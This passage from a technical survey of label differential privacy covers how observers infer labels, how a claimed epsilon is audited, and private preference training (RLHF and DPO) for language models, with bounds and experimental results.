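With a negligible $\delta$, the limit on the observer's advantage is 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 46 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 76 at $\varepsilon = 2$. The limit is loose for yes/no labels. If the features make both labels equally likely, a single report at $\varepsilon = 1$ is right 73% of the time, which is 23 points better than guessing from the features alone.

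#### Experiments on advertising clicks

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on a million records from Criteo, where about 97% of people did not click on the advertisement. An attacker who always guesses "no click" would be right that often without learning anything. Wu and colleagues therefore gave more credit for correctly guessing a click, so that a constant guess scored 0.5 out of 1. The best score of any model on new examples was 0.676, which they used as an estimate of the Bayes classifier's score. The attack scored only slightly above 0.676 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and below it at $\varepsilon \le 2$.

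At $\varepsilon \le 2$, every private model predicted clicks worse than giving everyone the same 3% chance. These models had little to leak, so their results are less reassuring than they look. The result at $\varepsilon = 8$ is more informative because some of the models were nearly as good as those trained without privacy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might have found more leakage.

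#### What each side gets right

Wu and colleagues are right that a model's prediction about someone isn't necessarily a failure of label DP. A patient would have received almost the same prediction if they had lied about their diagnosis. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) makes a similar argument about the US census. If studies show that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk, even if he took part in no study. Calling this a breach would, in the paper's words, "define science to be a privacy attack".

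The critics are right that the inference can still hurt someone. No real observer has the ideal Bayes classifier, so an insurer with no medical knowledge might learn a great deal from the hospital's model even though the insurer's advantage by Wu and colleagues' measure is zero. The hospital can't conclude from label DP that such predictions are harmless.

The two sides also agree that it matters whether the observer already knows the features. Wu and colleagues prove that full DP gives a stronger guarantee against an observer who doesn't. On CIFAR-10, the best guess without the training labels is right 10% of the time if the observer can't see the image and more than 80% of the time if they can. A hospital that publishes previously private features therefore makes the labels easier to guess, and $\varepsilon$ does not measure that increase.

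### What different observers learn

The central guarantee limits only what outsiders can infer, because the curator has the true diagnosis. The local guarantee also limits what the learner can infer. If the learner initially thinks a patient has a 90% chance of having flu, seeing the noisy label changes that estimate to 96% or 77%, depending on the label.

The learner may still predict many labels correctly. Wu and colleagues cite an attack on a system in which one party has the features and another has the labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the party with the features could infer the labels with an AUC of 0.75. This AUC alone doesn't show how much of the information came from the labels rather than the features.

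Two observers can also learn different amounts at the same $\varepsilon$. Suppose 100 patients have the same features and each has a 10% risk of illness. One observer sees that a particular patient's randomized report is "ill". Another sees only a curator's count of ill patients with Laplace noise added, and this noisy count is about one standard deviation above average. The table shows their estimates for that patient at $\varepsilon = 1$.

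| What the observer sees | If the observer knows only the 10% risk | If the observer also knows the other 99 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own noisy report | 23% | 23% |
| The curator's noisy count | 13% | Up to 23% |

With a yes/no label, the noisy report always changes an observer's odds on the label by the full factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the observer knows about other people. The count changes them by that much only for an observer who knows nearly all the other diagnoses, and even then only about two times in three. Most observers know far less, and their uncertainty about the other patients hides this patient's diagnosis.

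A trained model is usually more like the count, because each prediction depends on many people's labels. An observer with a file of noisy labels can train the same model, then use each person's own report to update the prediction for that person. In the flu example, the observer might estimate a patient's risk at 90% from other patients' reports, then raise it to 96% using the patient's own report. Someone with only the model would still estimate about 90%.

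### Label inference audits

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an output helps an attacker who already knows how the features relate to the labels. The additive measure is the increase in the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. The multiplicative measure is the change in the log odds, which for pure label DP is at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction.

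For randomized response on a yes/no label, they calculate the additive advantage exactly. Let $\eta$ be the probability of "yes" given the person's features, and let $\pi = 1/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ be the chance that the report is false. The advantage is

$$\min\{\eta, 1 - \eta\} - \pi$$

if $\eta$ lies between $\pi$ and $1 - \pi$, and zero otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $\pi$ is 26.9%, so the advantage is zero for the patient with a 90% chance of flu. "Flu" is the best guess whatever the patient reports, although the attacker becomes more or less confident in it. On one dataset, Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured an average advantage of only 0.00095 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with Wu and colleagues' general limit of 0.46.

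They also audited label aggregation, a method that advertising systems use. It sorts people at random into groups, called bags, and publishes the share of positive labels in each bag without noise. If everyone in a bag has the same label, the share reveals all of their labels with certainty, even though no individual label is published, and the multiplicative measure is infinite. With bags of eight and evenly split labels, this happens to about one bag in 128. If only 3% of people click, about 78% of bags contain no clicks.

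In experiments on physics data and advertising clicks, randomized response gave the best accuracy for a given multiplicative leakage, but the methods were about equal by the additive measure. An average can hide the few bags that reveal all their labels, so a company relying on it could wrongly conclude that aggregation is safe. Adding Laplace noise to each bag's total gives a label DP guarantee and keeps the multiplicative measure finite.

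These measures depend on a good estimate of what the attacker already knows. Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimated that knowledge with a classifier trained without privacy. They warn that the results will be wrong if the attacker has significant other information or if a company uses the same labels in several releases.

### What an audit can show about a claimed epsilon

A different kind of audit tests the curator's stated $\varepsilon$. The most direct method is to run the training program many times on each of two neighbouring datasets and see how well an attacker can tell the results apart. This can catch a coding mistake in the amount of noise, but it takes a lot of computation for a large network.

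*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* describes a cheaper method that needs only one trained model and leaves its training data unchanged:

1. A second model, trained on other data, supplies a plausible substitute label for each training example.
2. For each example, the auditor flips a coin and shows the attacker either the true training label or the substitute.
3. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which one it is, and can skip examples.
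4. The auditor calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could plausibly explain the number of correct guesses.

An attacker who guesses without using the model should be right half the time. Under a pure guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1$, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. If the attacker gets 900 out of 1,000 right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 2, which contradicts the claimed value of 1.

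The table shows the range of average results across the training methods that the paper tested.

| Stated $\varepsilon$ | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Measured on Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| 8 | – | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.86 to 2.22 | – |
| No privacy | 2.13 to 2.53 | 1.31 to 1.60 |

A model trained without privacy has no finite $\varepsilon$, yet the audit measured only about 2 on CIFAR-10. A curator who claimed $\varepsilon = 3$ but added no noise would probably have passed the audit. A low result can't confirm a claim, because the attack may just have been weak.

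An audit can also overstate the leakage if the substitute labels are unrealistic, because the attacker can then spot them without using the trained model. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, show that picking the best of several results makes the stated confidence too high. When they re-analysed earlier audits, results exceeded the proven limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed, and valid methods gave results 5% to 93% lower. The method in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* makes this kind of selection, trying 100 different numbers of guesses and reporting the highest $\varepsilon$, although the paper says that a fixed number gives similar results.

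A simple remedy is to require more confidence from each attempt. For 95% confidence overall across 100 attempts, each attempt needs 99.95% confidence. Dorseuil and colleagues note that this correction matters when a regulator audits a company's claim, since a faulty calculation could lead the regulator to accuse a company that had followed the rules.

Even a perfect audit of a model would not show whether the curator kept the true labels secure or used them in other releases. The observational audit also needs the true training labels, so either the curator runs it and others must trust the curator's report of the result, or the curator shares the labels with an outside auditor.

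Local label DP is easier to check than central label DP, because an auditor can test the randomizer on made-up labels. If the auditor runs a yes/no randomizer 100,000 times on the same label at $\varepsilon = 1$, the share of reports that match the label gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$ with a standard error of about 0.007. This test would detect almost any error in the reporting probabilities, but it would not reveal whether the learner can predict the randomizer's random numbers.

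## An application: human preference labels for language models

Developers fine-tune language models on people's choices between two answers. A rater reads a prompt and two model-written answers, and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

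A preference label can reveal something about the person who gave it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater's choice between answers to a politically charged prompt can expose the rater's beliefs, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers, whose ratings of a model's recommendations may reveal their own strategies and how much risk they accept.

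In label DP terms, the rater's choice is the label, the rater is the label holder, and the prompt and the two answers are the features. The curator is whoever receives the true choices, which may be the developer or a labelling firm it hires. Treating the features as public is reasonable for some datasets. In one OpenAI used, the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model wrote the summaries, and only the raters' choices between summaries are personal.

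### Flipping choices and correcting for it

Under local label DP, the rater's device runs randomized response on the choice, flipping it with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, which is 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 47.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a reward and raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$\sigma(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}},$$

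where $h$ is A's reward minus B's. If $h = 2$, 88% of raters prefer A. After flipping at $\varepsilon = 1$, only 68% of the reports name A, and a learner who ignores the noise will estimate $h$ at about 0.74. However strongly people prefer A, that estimate will not exceed $\varepsilon$ on a large sample, because at most 73% of the reports can be expected to name A.

In DPO, $h$ comes from the language model itself:

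$$h = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the probability under the model it started from, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. If A is the answer that the rater reported, the ordinary loss is $-\ln \sigma(h)$. The loss for the opposite choice is larger by exactly $h$, so the general debiasing formula for two labels simplifies to

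$$\tilde{\ell} = -\ln \sigma(h) - \frac{h}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the correction subtracts $0.58h$. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan derived this loss for reward models, up to a constant factor, in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023). The extra term is linear, so it doesn't change the curvature of the loss, which lets them prove an error bound at every $\varepsilon$. But like the debiased log loss for diagnoses, this loss has no lower limit.

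The learner can instead fit the probability of the noisy report directly. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a report is truthful, the loss is

$$-\ln\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma(h) + (1 - \alpha)\,\sigma(-h)\bigr),$$

which stays between 0.31 and 1.31 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the error of this method only when $\varepsilon$ was above a threshold that depends on the range of the rewards. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later proved that it achieves a near-optimal rate at every $\varepsilon$, so the debiased loss is not necessary for a good guarantee.

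### How much a curator helps

Chowdhury and colleagues study how accurately a learner can estimate a reward model in both the local and the central model. They assume that:

- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer.
- The features and weights are bounded.
- The pairs of answers differ enough in every direction for the learner to estimate all the weights.

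The table shows how the error in the weights depends on the number of choices $n$, leaving out constants, minor logarithmic factors and a problem-dependent factor that all three rows share.

| | Error |
|---|---|
| No privacy | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$ |
| Central label DP | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{\sqrt{d \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$ |
| Local label DP | $\dfrac{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} \cdot \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$ |

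Local privacy multiplies the error by 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and by 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the learner needs 4.7 and 400 times as many choices, respectively, to reach the same accuracy. These multiples are exact for estimating the share of raters who prefer A when raters are evenly split. When 90% of raters agree, the learner needs 11 times as many choices at $\varepsilon = 1$, the same multiple as for the hospital estimating a 10% risk.

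The curator draws a random vector $w$, adds $w \cdot \theta$ (where $\theta$ is the weights) and a small regularizing term to the total loss, and publishes the weights that minimize the result. With 1,000 features and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the privacy term at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about 37% of the ordinary error for 100,000 choices and 4% for 10 million. In the local model, the multiple of 2.2 does not shrink as data grow. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for the central model still differ by a factor of about $d$, so a better method may exist. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) also finds that central privacy reduces accuracy little when the dataset is large. In its setting, the error shrinks exponentially as data grow, and privacy does not change the exponent once the dataset is large enough.

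#### From rewards to a language model

The developer wants accurate rewards only as a step towards a good language model. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measure a model by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes the true one.

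In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed set of noisy choices. It estimates the rewards, lowers the estimates for answers that the data cover poorly, and then shifts the starting model towards answers with high estimates. If the starting model covers the best model's answers well enough, the shortfall from the best model is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)^2 n}$$

for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, up to logarithmic factors. Wu, Thareja and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for large $n$. Earlier work on local label DP, which measured reward without the penalty, had a shortfall of order $1/((e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\sqrt{n})$. The new rate is faster because the objective is different, and noisy choices are worth no more than before. Under both analyses, 10,000 choices count as about 2,100 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 25 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

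In the online setting, the language model writes new answers during training. For each prompt, one answer comes from the current best model and the other from a version that favours answers with uncertain rewards. Wu, Thareja and colleagues prove that this second version's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\ln T$, multiplied by $1/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Computing the uncertainty is infeasible for large models, so they tested only the offline method.

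Central privacy can be more accurate than local privacy even when it protects more of the data. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares local protection of the choice with central protection of the prompt, the answers and the choice together. Leaving out constants, local privacy multiplies the error without privacy by $(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, and central privacy multiplies it by $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. These factors are 2.2 and 2.0 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but 20 and 4.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The central method has to draw a model at random from all the candidates, which is not practical for language models, so the central result is only theoretical for now.

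### Errors before and after the noise

Some choices will be wrong for reasons other than privacy. A rater may misread a question or click the wrong button before the device adds noise. Errors after the noise do more damage, and they may occur because someone tampers with the noisy reports or because a dishonest rater sends a report without running the randomizer.

Suppose 10,000 raters compare the same two answers at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 60% prefer A. If 500 of A's supporters choose B by mistake, the debiased estimate falls to 55% on average. If someone instead changes 500 of the noisy reports from A to B, it falls to 49% on average, and B appears to win. As with dishonest label holders, debiasing multiplies the change in the reports by $c = (e^{\varepsilon} + 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, which is about 2.2 here. When a mistake is made before the noise is added, the noise shrinks its effect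 on the reports by the same factor on average, so debiasing only restores the effect to its original size.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove bounds for both orders when rewards are linear. *SquareχPO* extends the comparison to general classes of models, and Weng and colleagues tighten its bounds. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the choices is corrupt, the resulting error is at most of this order:

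| | Corruption before the noise | Corruption after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | $c\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| *SquareχPO* | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | $\sqrt{c\alpha}$ |
| Weng and colleagues | $\alpha$ | $c\alpha$ |

The first row assumes an attacker who can inspect the data and pick which choices to change, while the other two assume random corruption. More data does not reduce any of these errors. With 1% corruption at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the last row gives 0.01 if the corruption comes first and 0.2 if the noise does. The learner can use the same algorithm in both cases, so it doesn't need information about which came first.

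With a curator, the preference labels can only be corrupted before the curator adds noise. In *SquareχPO*'s bound for that case, the error from privacy is simply added to the error from corruption.

### Experiments on language models

Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested the debiased DPO loss on GPT2-large, a small model by current standards. They used 1,697 financial prompts that GPT-4o had written, each with a low-risk and a high-risk answer. The low-risk answer was always preferred. A larger model judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the starting model's.

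Wu, Thareja and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 38,821 real choices from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained a reward model on noisy choices and then used it to train the language model.

| Model | $\varepsilon$ | Win rate with private training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 0.1 | 59.0% | 55.4% without debiasing |
| | 0.5 | 65.8% | 60.4% without debiasing |
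| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 53.0% | 53.8% before preference training |
| | 0.5 | 55.4% | 53.8% before preference training |
| | 2 | 60.7% | 53.8% before preference training |

The GPT2 results suggest that debiasing helps, but the private win rates had standard deviations of about 5 points across five runs. The task was also unusually easy, since the model only had to learn one rule, to prefer low risk.

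The Llama results are more informative about real preferences. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, preference training did not help. The gain at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ could be due to chance, because a win rate measured on 2,313 test examples has a standard error of about one percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 2$, where the device flips only 12% of choices, the gain is clear. DPO without privacy reached 70.4%, but it is a different training method, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

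Zhou, Wu and Orabona also corrupted 10% of the choices. As the theory predicts, corruption did less harm when it came before the noise than when it came after. The win rates were 69.6% and 65.4% respectively at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 64.4% and 58.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In their set-up, about 40% of the final choices were wrong at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ if corruption came first, compared with 44% if it came second.

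Both experiments leave a gap in the privacy guarantee because the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred answers, without noise, before the preference training. That model may give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one and so reveal the choice. Zhou, Wu and Orabona built their fine-tuning set from the same synthetic choices. The fine-tuning and preference sets used by Wu, Thareja and colleagues each have 38,821 training examples, which suggests that they also come from the same choices. The stated $\varepsilon$ then covers only the preference training. A developer could close the gap by fine-tuning on the answers named in the noisy reports, or on both answers.

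#### Larger models and use by developers

Jiang and colleagues used a method called PrivDPO to train Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They observe that swapping a rater's choice moves the DPO gradient along a single direction, which anyone can compute from the prompt and answers. Adding noise in that direction is enough to hide the choice, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. PrivDPO adds this noise by randomly rescaling each example's loss, so it doesn't need to compute or store a separate gradient for each example.

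Jiang and colleagues report that PrivDPO did better than the other private methods they tested. They criticize randomized response for biasing DPO, but the debiased loss removes that bias. The gradient of the debiased loss also varies only along the single direction. A choice is a yes/no label, so no pure $\varepsilon$-private message about it contains more information than a randomized response report. Any advantage of PrivDPO at equal privacy must therefore come from how the training uses the message.

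Three of the PrivDPO paper's six authors work at Alibaba, so at least one large developer has taken part in this research, though this doesn't show that Alibaba trains its released models this way. A developer who wanted to try the local approach would need little new code, because TRL, an open-source training library, already includes the debiased DPO loss. The developer only has to select it and enter the flip probability.

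### Private prompts and raters with many choices

The assumption that only the choice is private fails when raters write their own prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom and picks the second answer reveals much more in the question than in the choice. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that label DP does not address leakage from the text, and it protects the prompt, answers and choice together. Flipping the choice on the user's device does little to protect the user, since the chatbot's operator has already received the question. The user needs full DP for whatever the operator releases.

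A second problem is that one rater usually makes many choices, and several of them may reflect the same political view. If each choice is protected at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for 50 choices together weakens to $\varepsilon = 50$. Zhang and colleagues therefore study label DP at the user level.

Suppose $n$ raters make $m$ choices each. Randomized response has to divide each rater's total $\varepsilon$ among those choices, so the error is proportional to

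$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon/m} - 1} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

which is about $2\sqrt{m}/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ when $\varepsilon/m$ is small. Asking each rater for more choices then makes the model worse. With 50 choices and a total of $\varepsilon = 8$, the device flips 46% of them. It would do better to report only four choices, picked at random, at $\varepsilon = 2$ each. By the formula, this reduces the error by 63%.

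Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, needs a curator. At each training step, it:

1. Averages the gradients from each sampled rater's choices.
2. Checks, with some noise, that most of these averages are close together.
3. Leaves out raters whose averages are far from the rest.
4. Averages the remaining raters' gradients and adds noise in proportion to how far apart they can be.

A rater's average becomes more stable as $m$ grows, so the method can add less noise for the same number of raters in a step. Its error bound shrinks as $1/(\varepsilon n\sqrt{m})$, ignoring its dependence on the number of features. However, the third step may exclude people whose preferences really differ from the majority's.

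Zhang and colleagues tested summarization with 1,800 raters and 50 choices per rater, using Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. AUP-RLHF did better than the other private methods, including randomized response applied to all 50 choices. But at $\varepsilon = 3$, the starting model's summaries beat those of every private method more than half the time. On Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF won 39% of these comparisons at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 63% at $\varepsilon = 8$.
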